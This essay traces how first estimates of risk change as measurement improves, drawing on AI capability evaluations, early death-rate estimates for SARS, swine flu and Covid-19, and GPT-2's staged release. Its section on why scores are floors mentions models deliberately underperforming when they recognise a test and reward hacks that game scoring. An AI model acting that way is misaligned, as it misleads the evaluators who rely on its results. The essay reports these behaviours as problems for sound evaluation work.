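# How first estimates of a new AI risk change as testing improves

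## What it means for a risk estimate to drift

People want to know how dangerous a new AI system or a new disease is well before anyone can measure the danger properly. The early estimate, meaning the first published assessment of how capable or dangerous it is, therefore rests on brief tests, immature tools and few cases. Drift is the movement of that estimate, up or down, as later evidence comes in. It has practical consequences in AI because developers tie their precautions to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Better testing can put a model above a threshold that it tested below a few months earlier, even if the model has not changed.

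Two recent results point in opposite directions. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the estimated time horizon of frontier models on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when only the token budget changed. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate (usually 50%, here 80%). A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, a measure of the computing power spent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which AI helped beginners less than forecasters had expected.

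The hacking figure is for models working alone, while the laboratory figure is for people working with models. Comparing the two therefore may not show that testers underrate AI at hacking and overrate it at biology.

### Ability, uplift and harm

Ability is what a model can do. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the internet alone. Harm is the damage people suffer as a result. Some apparent drift in risk estimates occurs only because people quote a figure for one of these as though it described another.

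A model's ability gives users uplift only if they can get the good answer out of it and recognise that answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and reject bad replies, while novices may not know which replies are bad. Uplift also varies with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices working on biology problems at a computer scored about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a much clearer gain than novices showed in laboratory work.

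Further steps separate uplift from harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that judging risk in practice means examining who uses the system in real deployments, how they use it, and with what consequences.

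Each quantity has its own kind of evidence, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separates benchmark scores, uplift studies and reports of real incidents. A tester can score a new model in a week or two, but a large human trial can take months, and incidents happen unpredictably. The early estimate is therefore nearly always an estimate of ability, and readers infer the rest. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes making this inference formally, by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This will work as long as the new model has the same relation between scores and uplift as older models did.

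### What makes an estimate move

Suppose a published figure goes from 2 to 14. Before calling the 2 a mistake, one has to know what happened in between.

A risk estimate may change because testers have measured the same system better. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, estimates time horizons for software work. It collects over a hundred tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person (mostly by paying people to do them), runs the model six times on each, and fits a curve of success against human working time. The 50% horizon is the working time at which the curve crosses one half. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting. The measurements changed because the old numbers were wrong, not because any model had changed.

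Epidemiologists have names for the common sources of this kind of error. Delay bias makes a disease look too mild early on, because recent patients who will die have not yet died. Ascertainment bias arises because doctors notice severe cases more often than mild ones, and it tends to make a disease look too deadly.

A risk estimate may drift because a newer system has arrived. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. It later cut the figure to 4.7 months, and then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even that trend predicted. Their results undermined the trend line, which was a forecast about systems that did not exist yet, but the older models' scores could all still be accurate. An assessment of one model is not a forecast, although people sometimes read it as a verdict on AI in general and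 then feel misled when the next model does better.

An estimate can also drift because the question changed. Disease outbreaks give a clear example. The case fatality risk is the share of identified cases that end in death, and the infection fatality risk is the share of all infections, detected or not, that end in death. Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 identified cases and 30 deaths, which gives a case fatality risk of 3%. If another 5,000 people had infections so mild that no doctor saw them, the infection fatality risk is 30 in 6,000, or 0.5%. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper that printed 3% in spring and 0.5% in autumn would appear to be reporting a sixfold correction. The same thing happens in AI when a result about novices answering questions at a computer is followed by a result about novices growing cells in a dish.

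A changed estimate shows that the original assessment was wrong only if the change comes from better measurement of the same system. In practice, better measurement is mixed with other causes. Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of METR's test, added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, according to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*. Dropping flawed tasks is better measurement. Adding longer ones is harder to classify, because METR defines the horizon relative to its own collection of tasks, so changing the collection partly changes what is being measured.

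### Getting a model to show its best

With AI models, much of the correction comes from elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of in a test. An early test can underestimate a model, just as a trial shift would underestimate a cook who had ten minutes and no knives. Testers can add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They can also give the model a larger token budget, which lets it work for longer, or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a chosen kind of task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's performance in a test and the best it could have achieved.

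The gap can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Some of these techniques are simple, such as asking the model in the prompt to split the problem into parts, or having it produce several answers and keeping the best.

It is fair to object that fine-tuning a model during testing produces a different model from the one being assessed. Whether fine-tuning should count depends on who else could do it. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a tester who leaves out fine-tuning has assessed only a version that users can change. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) gives this reason for including fine-tuning, and extends it to models that someone might steal.

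The same guidelines sort failures by how a tester should treat them. Spurious failures can be removed with a little work. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. METR advises testers to fix these failures or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix, and testers should count them as failures after making an honest effort to fix them on practice tasks. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task hurts performance on another. For example, a model that carefully checks every step may use up its budget before it finishes. METR called all this "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way.

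### Why a score is usually a floor

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a failure may be due to either the model or the tester. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude from this, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that tests can set lower bounds on a model's ability but never upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to know that they have seen its best possible performance. They add that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

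They are right that nobody can prove the absence of an ability this way, but their stronger claim, that a failed test gives no strong evidence of absence, seems to depend on the effort behind the test. A failure after an afternoon's work is weak evidence, but a failure after months of work by several teams with tools, fine-tuning and large budgets is much stronger. To tell some of these cases apart, AISI's testers plot the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound. If the curve has gone flat, more budget will probably not help, though better tools or further training might still raise the score. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's curve went flat within its usual budget.

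A test result can also overstate a model's ability, in which case it is not a true floor. METR warns testers about solutions memorised from the training data, tasks on which a lucky guess scores well, and incorrect automatic scoring. It also has people review runs for reward hacks, in which the model games the scoring without doing the work. Even a true floor for one task may not be a floor for the danger that the task represents, because many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability is only a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the tester elicited that ability.

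An estimate is usually a best guess that may be too high or too low, whereas a lower bound allows only for the true value to be higher. If the true value turns out to be 14 hours, "at least 2 hours" is still correct, but "about 2 hours" is wrong. Turning a lower bound into a best guess requires adding an allowance for performance that the test failed to bring out, and METR has suggested that testers build in a safety margin of this kind.

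### Why most estimates of a small risk should fall

Once somebody has stated a best guess as a probability, a rule limits how they can expect it to move. A well-calibrated person's probability today equals the expected value of their probability tomorrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), derives this in a few lines. Let H be the hypothesis and E some piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

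P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities the person might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of each. If that average were higher than today's probability, the person should raise today's probability now.

The rule constrains the average change in estimates, though people often think it constrains how many rise or fall. Suppose a well-calibrated assessor gives each of 100 unrelated dangers a probability of 1%, and later work settles every one. About 99 will turn out to be nothing, and their estimates will fall to zero. One will turn out to be real, and its estimate will rise to 100%. The falls total 99 percentage points and the rise is also 99 points, so the average change is zero. Someone who only counted the changes would find 99 falls and one rise, and might accuse the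 assessor of scaremongering even though the assessor made no error.

An honest estimate of a small risk can also drift up. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles on, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. There is an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%; otherwise it will drop to zero. They should therefore expect to grow more worried about something that will probably not happen. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI are similar, in that they expect the dangerous technology to probably arrive and probably be survivable.

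A calibrated person should think there is at most a 1-in-x chance that their probability will ever rise to x times its current value. Someone at 1%, for example, should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. In 2021, Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled that figure. Under this rule, he should have given such an increase less than a 50% chance in advance. He says that new evidence may have justified the increase, but also that he may just have been wrong.

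*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a better way to judge a whole record of estimates than counting rises and falls. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a rational forecaster, total movement should equal, on average, the uncertainty that the evidence removed. The 100 dangers pass this test. Each begins with an uncertainty of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and ends with none. The 99 falls to zero contribute 0.0001 each and the one rise to 100% contributes 0.9801, for a total of 0.99, or 0.0099 per danger. Among more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the rule permits, so on average these forecasters changed their minds too much for what they had learned.

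Augenblick and Rabin's method needs many forecasts, and the forecasts must be probabilities. Most early estimates in AI are quantities, such as a horizon in hours. For quantities, they prove that no sequence of revised expectations is suspicious unless one knows how uncertain the forecaster was. A jump from 2 hours to 14 is suspicious if the tester had said "between 1 and 3", but not if the tester had said "somewhere between 1 and 30". The rule doesn't apply to a lower bound, because nobody offers one as an average of the possible outcomes. Anyone who reads "at least 2 hours" can expect better tools to raise the number, and has good reason to allow for the increase now.

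## SARS, swine flu and Covid-19: how early death rates went wrong

The simplest way to estimate how deadly a new disease is, and usually the first tried, is to divide the deaths so far by the cases so far, both of which health ministries publish. The answer would be correct at the end of an outbreak if doctors had found every infection. Delay bias lowers the ratio while an outbreak is growing, because some patients already counted as cases will die later. Ascertainment bias raises it while mild infections go uncounted.

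### Patients who have not yet died

Suppose that a disease kills 10% of the people who catch it, that death always comes 17 days after the first symptoms, and that the number of cases doubles every 7 days. On the day the total reaches 1,000 cases, only the patients who were already ill 17 days earlier have had time to die. Seventeen days is about 2.4 doublings, so about 186 people were ill by then, and about 19 of them have died. Dividing 19 deaths by 1,000 cases gives a death rate of 1.9%, but another 81 of the 1,000 will die. If the outbreak stopped that day, the ratio would climb from 1.9% to 10% over the next 17 days even though the disease had not changed.

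For an outbreak that grows exponentially at a rate r per day, the general rule is

observed risk = true risk × average of e^(−r × delay),

where the delay is the time from first symptoms to death among those who die. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time, which here is 0.099 per day, and e^(−0.099 × 17) is 0.186. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, derive the rule and call the multiplier the factor of underestimation. To correct a crude ratio, one divides by it.

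The formula requires averaging the exponential terms, which gives a different answer from plugging in the average delay. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean T, with some patients dying within days and a few surviving for months, the multiplier becomes 1/(1 + rT). With the same mean of 17 days, the multiplier is 0.37, so the true death rate of 10% appears as 3.7%. That is twice the figure for a fixed delay, because the early deaths are counted in time. A correction therefore needs the spread of the delays as well as their mean, and early in an outbreak there are few deaths to estimate either from.

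While an outbreak grows exponentially, counting more cases does not correct the estimated death rate. Dividing deaths so far by cases so far gives a figure that is too low by the same factor at 1,000 cases as at 100,000, so the statistical uncertainty shrinks around the wrong number. *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic* (Garske, Legrand and colleagues, 2009) simulated an influenza pandemic in the UK and found that this crude ratio was far too low for much of the epidemic, with a confidence interval narrow enough to look trustworthy. The bias fades only after the epidemic peaks, so the reported death rate tends to rise as an outbreak comes under control, which can look as though the virus is becoming more dangerous.

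### Infections that nobody counted

A much milder disease might kill 0.05% of the people it infects, or 50 out of every 100,000. If doctors identify all 50 deaths but only one infection in 20, they record 50 deaths among 5,000 cases, a death rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times too high, and waiting for more deaths would not correct it.

The error in the measured death rate depends on how much better doctors are at finding deaths than at finding infections. If they also missed half the deaths in the same outbreak, the measured death rate would be 0.5%. Doctors do miss some deaths. Garske and colleagues point out that influenza can raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which doctors may never connect with it. Detection also changes during an outbreak. Doctors may test widely while cases are few, then keep the tests for hospital patients once laboratories are overwhelmed, which raises the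 measured death rate.

This bias is harder to correct than delay bias. Statisticians can work out the delay from the dates of illness and death in the case records, but those records have no information about people who were never counted. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, say that every proposed correction for missed mild cases needs another source of data, and that the size of the error may stay uncertain for a long time because nobody yet knows how mild the disease can be. Requiring a laboratory test before counting someone as a case may reduce the bias if the test picks up mild illness, or worsen it if doctors mostly test the very sick.

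### Both errors at once

If the mild disease caused the fast-growing outbreak, missed infections would raise the crude ratio and delayed deaths would lower it. Suppose the true risk is 0.05%, doctors find one infection in 20 and every death, cases double every 7 days, and death takes 17 days. The crude ratio is then 0.05% × 20 × 0.186, or about 0.19%, which is nearly four times too high. If doctors found one infection in 5, the two errors would almost cancel, and the ratio would be about right by luck. If they found every second infection, it would be about 0.02%, less than half the true risk. Whether the ratio is too high or too low depends on which error is larger, and that differs between diseases and even between months of the same outbreak.

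When growth stops in this example, the delay bias disappears and the ratio rises from 0.19% to 1%, further from the true risk per infection. A statistician who corrected for delay alone would also get 1%. That would be a good estimate of the case fatality risk, given how doctors were finding cases, but a worse estimate of the infection fatality risk than the crude 0.19%.

### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China to other countries in early 2003. According to the Hong Kong SARS Expert Committee's *Chronology*, the World Health Organization (WHO) put the case fatality rate at around 3% in March and 4% on 11 April. *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (CIDRAP News, 2003) reports that officials later cited 6% to 7%. On 7 May, WHO raised its estimate to 14% to 15%.

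WHO had counted 495 deaths among 6,903 cases that day, a crude ratio of 7.2%, so the published figure doubled because WHO changed its method. The U.S. Embassy in Tokyo reprinted the WHO statement as *U.N. Health Agency Puts Overall SARS Death Rate at 14-15 Percent*. In it, WHO explained that SARS patients typically died after several weeks of illness, so dividing deaths by cases gave an underestimate. WHO had instead analysed how long individual patients took to die or recover, and estimated death rates of 14% in Singapore and 15% in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's crude ratio was only 5.3% on 17 April, according to *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, and ended at 17%.

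Some people thought the climb meant the virus was evolving to become more lethal. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2005), in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio*, attribute the apparent trend to how people had calculated the ratio, and think the trend added to public alarm. A separate worry about mutation had better grounds. The committee's chronology records speculation in late April about a large cluster at a Hong Kong housing estate, where more patients needed intensive care than elsewhere and some younger, previously healthy people were dying. Delay alone would not have produced this pattern, but a heavy dose of virus might have explained it as well as a mutation.

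Ghani and colleagues used the Hong Kong records to test which methods of estimating the death rate would have worked at the time. They excluded patients who had caught SARS while in hospital for something else, along with some incomplete records. This left 1,606 of the 1,755 cases, of whom 14.2% eventually died. For each of seven dates from 2 April onwards, they applied four methods to what doctors would have known by then and compared the estimates with what eventually happened to the same patients. In the first week of April, when the epidemic was already declining, 86% of outcomes were still unknown.

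Early on, dividing deaths by all cases gave a death rate that was much too low. Dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries did reasonably well on most dates, although on 16 April the estimate was too low and its confidence interval missed the true value. This method works if patients take about as long to die as to recover, and in Hong Kong both took an average of 23 days from admission. The match was partly a coincidence, because hospital guidelines determined when patients could go home. At the time, WHO thought the method gave too high a figure because SARS patients died faster than they recovered, but Galvani, Lei and Jewell (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, noted that new data from Hong Kong suggested the opposite.

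The two more complex estimators also used data from patients who were still in hospital. One assumed that the times to death and recovery followed a particular mathematical curve. It worked well until the end of April, but its later estimates were too high because the curve fitted the data badly. The other adapted the Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool for following patients when some outcomes are unknown. For each day after admission, it calculates what fraction of the patients still in hospital died that day and what fraction went home. It combines these daily fractions to get the chance of each outcome so far, then assumes that the remaining patients will die or recover in the same proportion. Its estimates were too low before 30 April but reliable from then on, once fewer than 40% of outcomes were unknown.

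None of the four was good on every date. When more than 60% of outcomes are unknown, Ghani and colleagues recommend giving a range. Its lower end is the estimated chance of having died so far, and its upper end assumes that everyone who has not yet recovered will die. If the estimated chance of having died were 5% and the chance of having recovered were 30%, the range would run from 5% to 70%. The true death rate lay inside such ranges throughout the Hong Kong epidemic, but the ranges stayed wide until very late.

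Nishiura and colleagues later applied their formula to the same epidemic. Using data up to 27 March 2003, they estimated a death rate of 18.1%, with a confidence interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. This was impressively close to the final rate of 17.2%, but they assumed a mean delay of 35.9 days from first symptoms to death. Doctors could hardly have known that delay on 27 March, only 40 days after Hong Kong reported its first case. The test shows that the formula works when the delay is known, but not that anyone could have made this estimate in March.

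The error in early SARS death rates came mostly from delay bias, because few infections went undetected. Later blood tests of patients' contacts and the wider community found very few people who had caught SARS without being diagnosed. Ghani and colleagues conclude that the risk of death per hospital admission was essentially the risk per infection, and warn that this is usually untrue of other epidemics.

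Even so, the final number depends on which cases are counted. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015), based on data to the end of 2003, lists 774 deaths among 8,096 cases, or 9.6%. The May estimate of 14% to 15% is above that overall rate but in line with the rate outside mainland China, which was 15% (425 deaths among 2,769 cases). Mainland China had two-thirds of all cases and reported a fatality rate of 7%. According to the summary, Taiwan also discarded 325 cases from 11 July 2003 onwards. Of these, 135 had insufficient laboratory information, and 101 of those 135 patients had died. Taiwan's published fatality rate is 11%, but it would have been about 29% if those 135 cases had stayed in the count and their deaths had been attributed to SARS.

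### Swine flu in 2009

The early figures for swine flu, a new strain of influenza A(H1N1) detected in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, were mostly too high, and by much larger factors. By 4 May, Mexico had 822 laboratory-confirmed cases and 29 confirmed deaths, a ratio of 3.5%. Epidemiologists knew that hospitals there were mainly seeing severe cases, so they tried to estimate how many people in Mexico had caught the virus. Other countries were closely monitoring travellers from Mexico, and the number found infected gave a rough idea of how common infection was there. The best guess was 23,000 infections by late April. Dividing about 100 deaths by that number gave the first widely used estimate of the death rate, 0.4%. Only 9 of those deaths were laboratory-confirmed, and counting those alone would have given 0.04%.

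By 1 May, 2 of 399 confirmed patients in the United States had died, a crude ratio of 0.50%. Nishiura and colleagues used historical influenza data to assume a mean delay of 9 days before death. They calculated that the 399 cases gave about as much information as 163 patients whose outcomes were known, and raised the estimate to 1.23%. Because there were only two deaths, the confidence interval was wide, from 0.21% to 3.76%. The same adjustment raised Canada's estimate from 0.13% to 0.18%.

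Nishiura and colleagues also showed how to estimate the highest plausible risk of death when nobody has died. If C patients have fallen ill and a fraction u of them have had time to die, then the highest risk compatible with no deaths, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/(uC)). On 21 April the United States had 42 cases and no deaths. Because the outbreak was growing quickly, only about 13 of those patients had been ill long enough to have died, so the risk could still have been as high as 21%. They warned officials against calling a virus benign because a small number of cases had produced no deaths.

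Their correction dealt only with delay, and they said that using confirmed cases would overstate the risk per infection. They still concluded that the virulence was comparable to that of past pandemics, which later evidence has not supported. *Estimating the Disease Burden of 2009 Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1)* compared several countries and found fatality substantially lower than in the twentieth-century pandemics. The American correction adjusted correctly for delay, but it moved the estimate further from the risk to an infected person.

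Garske and colleagues published their warning in the medical journal *BMJ* in July 2009. By then there had been nearly 100,000 cases and 429 deaths, and crude fatality ratios of around 0.5% made the virus look fairly mild. They argued that such ratios could be too high or too low, and that comparisons between countries were especially unreliable. They thought Mexico's high ratio was more likely due to its focus on severe cases than to a more dangerous virus or sicker patients, and that the United States might also be starting to count mainly severe cases as its testing narrowed to hospital patients. Allowing for mild cases, they said, the true risk of death per case could be close to that of seasonal influenza, but the new strain might still kill many more people because far fewer had any immunity to it.

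A later Mexican study, *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death*, supports their reading. It found that 2% of patients who tested positive had died, and attributed the high figure largely to the difficulty of identifying mild cases. It also noted that estimates had varied between countries by a factor of 10 to 100, and that greater use of antiviral drugs elsewhere might explain part of the gap.

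Estimates fell as researchers found better ways to count infections. *The emerging influenza pandemic* (Wilson and Baker, 2009) used four rough methods to estimate a range for the risk of death in developed countries. *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza* (Donaldson et al., 2009) investigated every reported death in England and divided the number of deaths by official estimates of all cases, including those that no laboratory had confirmed. Two later papers could use data from the whole pandemic: *Systematic review of clinical and epidemiological features of the pandemic influenza* (Khandaker et al., 2011) and *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic* (Van Kerkhove et al., 2013). The second pooled blood surveys from 19 countries. These surveys tested for antibodies, which remain after an infection even if it caused no illness.

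| Estimate | Where | Deaths as a share of | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nishiura and colleagues, crude | United States, to 1 May 2009 | confirmed cases | 0.50% |
| Nishiura and colleagues, corrected for delay | United States, to 1 May 2009 | confirmed cases | 1.23% |
| Wilson and Baker | developed countries, July 2009 | infections with symptoms | 0.0004% to 0.06% |
| Donaldson and colleagues | England, 2009 | all estimated cases | 0.026% (0.011% to 0.066%) |
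| Khandaker and colleagues | several countries | confirmed cases | 2.9% |
| Khandaker and colleagues | several countries | all infections | 0.02% |
| Van Kerkhove and colleagues | 19 countries | all infections | about 0.02% |

Khandaker and colleagues report in the same review that the virus killed 2.9% of confirmed patients and 0.02% of everyone infected. The two rates are compatible because they cover different groups. If officials had counted every death, the rates would mean that laboratories had confirmed about one infection in 145. Most of the drop from the alarming early ratios to the later ones therefore came from measuring the risk to anyone infected instead of the risk to confirmed patients. The 0.4% estimate for Mexico, however, was already meant to cover all infections, so its fall to about 0.02% came mostly from better measurement, though Mexico's patients and their treatment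 may also have differed from those elsewhere.

The low average also hid very large differences by age. In England the estimated fatality was 11 per 100,000 cases for children aged 5 to 14 and 980 per 100,000 for people aged 65 and over. *Infection fatality risk of the pandemic A(H1N1)2009 virus in Hong Kong* put the risk below 1 per 100,000 infections in children and at 1,099 per 100,000 among people in their sixties, or about 1%, a rate most people had stopped worrying about by then. Two countries with different age mixes could publish very different death rates without either making a mistake.

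### Covid-19

Covid-19 combined both problems. It spread fast while patients who died often took weeks to do so, and a large share of infections were mild enough to go unnoticed. One of the earliest estimates came from Wuhan on 21 January 2020, when reports listed 4 deaths and 25 recoveries among hospital patients. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* divided 4 by 29 to get a fatality rate of 14%, with a confidence interval of 3.9% to 32%. The 29 were all hospital patients whose illness had ended, so people who later quoted such figures as the chance of dying from the virus were applying them to a much healthier population.

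Italy's crude ratio rose steeply in the spring. *Analysis of the Fatality Rate in Relation to Testing Capacity* put it at between 2% and 3% in early March and 12.8% on 13 April, when it had reached 18.1% in Lombardy, the worst-hit region. Delay explains part of the rise. The same analysis fitted curves to the cases and deaths to project the final ratio once the pending deaths had occurred, and on 13 April the projection for Italy was 13%. Delay bias had almost gone by then, so the large remaining error came from uncounted infections.

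*Monitoring trends and differences in COVID-19 case-fatality rates using decomposition methods* found that Italy's ratio rose from 4.3% on 9 March to 14.0% on 30 June, and that more than 90% of the rise came from higher fatality among patients of the same age. In Germany, the ratio more than doubled, almost entirely because the ages of cases changed. The Italian result does not establish that treatment was getting worse or the virus deadlier, because the ratio within every age group would also rise if testing narrowed or as patients already counted as cases died.

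The crude ratio could also be very low. In Qatar it was 0.14% on 10 July 2020, according to *Characterizing the Qatar advanced-phase SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a hundredth of Italy's figure ten days earlier. Qatar's epidemic had begun among its many working-age labourers and was only then spreading to the city households where nearly all its elderly people lived. The crude ratio was rising slowly as this happened.

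Most estimates of the death rate before vaccines that included undetected infections across whole populations were between about 0.3% and 1%, with far higher rates among the old. Anyone relying only on Italy's 14% would therefore have overestimated the risk to the average infected person. Even if the true rate in Italy was 1%, doctors there had identified only about one infection in 14, assuming they had counted every death. Qatar's 0.14% was below the range, so anyone relying only on that figure would probably have underestimated the risk.

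### Which corrections came in time

Lipsitch and colleagues list remedies for each bias in roughly the order in which they become practical. The simplest remedy for the delay between illness and death is to analyse only patients who fell ill long enough ago that any death would have been recorded, but this leaves very few patients early in an outbreak. Researchers can also use only patients whose outcome is known, though the estimate may be biased if survivors take more or less time to leave hospital than other patients take to die. A third option is to correct the crude ratio of deaths to cases with an estimate of the delay, as Nishiura and colleagues did.

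These corrections were available early enough to be useful. For SARS, WHO had a good estimate about eight weeks after its first alert in March, although Hong Kong's epidemic had already peaked. For swine flu, Nishiura and colleagues could take the delay from older influenza data instead of waiting for new deaths. Even public totals of cases and deaths may be enough. The time-shifted analysis cited above moves the curve of deaths back in time until it lines up with the curve of cases, then estimates the fatality rate from the ratio between them. Applied in hindsight to Hong Kong's SARS data, it gives a rate between 12% and 17% from 17 April onwards. For Covid-19, however, Ge and Sun (2020), in *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, simulated an epidemic and found that all three methods they compared, including one with a fixed allowance for delay, were biased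 early in the epidemic.

Missed infections take longer to correct for. One of the best remedies is to follow people from before they have symptoms, such as the healthy contacts of known patients. Because they enter the study before anyone knows how ill they will become, a mild infection is as likely to be counted as a fatal one, provided investigators test everybody. But if the true risk of death is 0.05%, a study would need 2,000 infected contacts to expect a single death.

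Garske and colleagues proposed a two-step method to avoid this problem. In the first weeks, while officials can still follow every known case, they measure the fraction who go to hospital. Later, when there are too many cases to follow, they measure the fraction of hospital patients who die. Multiplying the two gives the overall fatality rate. If the true rate were 0.5% and 5% of cases went to hospital, about 425 closely followed early cases and 500 hospital patients would be enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 50% of its true value. Dividing deaths by cases would require 3,200 closely followed cases for the same precision. The UK and other countries did monitor their first few hundred cases closely in 2009, so part of the necessary data existed. The method assumes that hospitals keep admitting the same kinds of patients, but they may not once beds run short. Any mild infections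 that early investigators missed would also distort the estimate.

Blood surveys come closest to counting everyone who was infected, but their results arrive late. Antibodies take time to appear. In April 2003, one of the available SARS tests could detect them reliably only from about 20 days after the first symptoms. When swine flu emerged, laboratories had no specific antibody test for the new strain. Pooled survey results from 19 countries appeared in 2013, long after officials had made their decisions about the 2009 pandemic.

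In the meantime, the most useful estimates of swine flu's death rate were rough. Wilson and Baker used four methods to produce a range whose highest figure was 150 times its lowest, and they stressed that it was provisional. They published it on 2 July 2009, less than three months after the virus was discovered, and both the later English estimate and the figure from the blood surveys fall inside it.

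## GPT-2 and AI persuasion: early warnings and later measurements

When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, outsiders had not yet had a chance to misuse it. Wilson and Baker could estimate a range for swine flu's death rate because people had already died of it, but the first assessment of GPT-2's danger only listed possible misuses. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It did not estimate how likely or how widespread these misuses would be, so it gave no figures to compare with later evidence.

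### Nine months of holding back GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt for a page or more. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI first published a version with 124 million and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and knew that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It published versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

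Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but the talk had declined by mid-May. A few people announced plans, but none seemed to have the skills to carry them out. OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it had thought. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but it could not see much of what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

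OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first test, a person picked the three or four most readable stories out of every 20. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the rate was around 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

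Hand-picked stories show only what a propagandist with an editor could do. To estimate what an automated spam operation could do, the second test used 300 stories from each version, cleaned up only by a simple program, and 200 readers per version. On a scale from 1 to 10, average credibility was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. No reader said that the story lacked a human author, although one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

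OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model. This argument covers only any danger the full model would add, so it depends on the 774-million-parameter version already being public. It does not establish whether publishing that version was safe.

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), co-written by an OpenAI employee, Brundage, found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, but that reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy. GPT-2 therefore had much of the ability that OpenAI had worried about, but there was little sign that its stories persuaded people.

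People disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. In February 2019, the digital rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing up the claim. An essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, urged the company to publish the model. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that AI researchers had to start considering how others might misuse their models.

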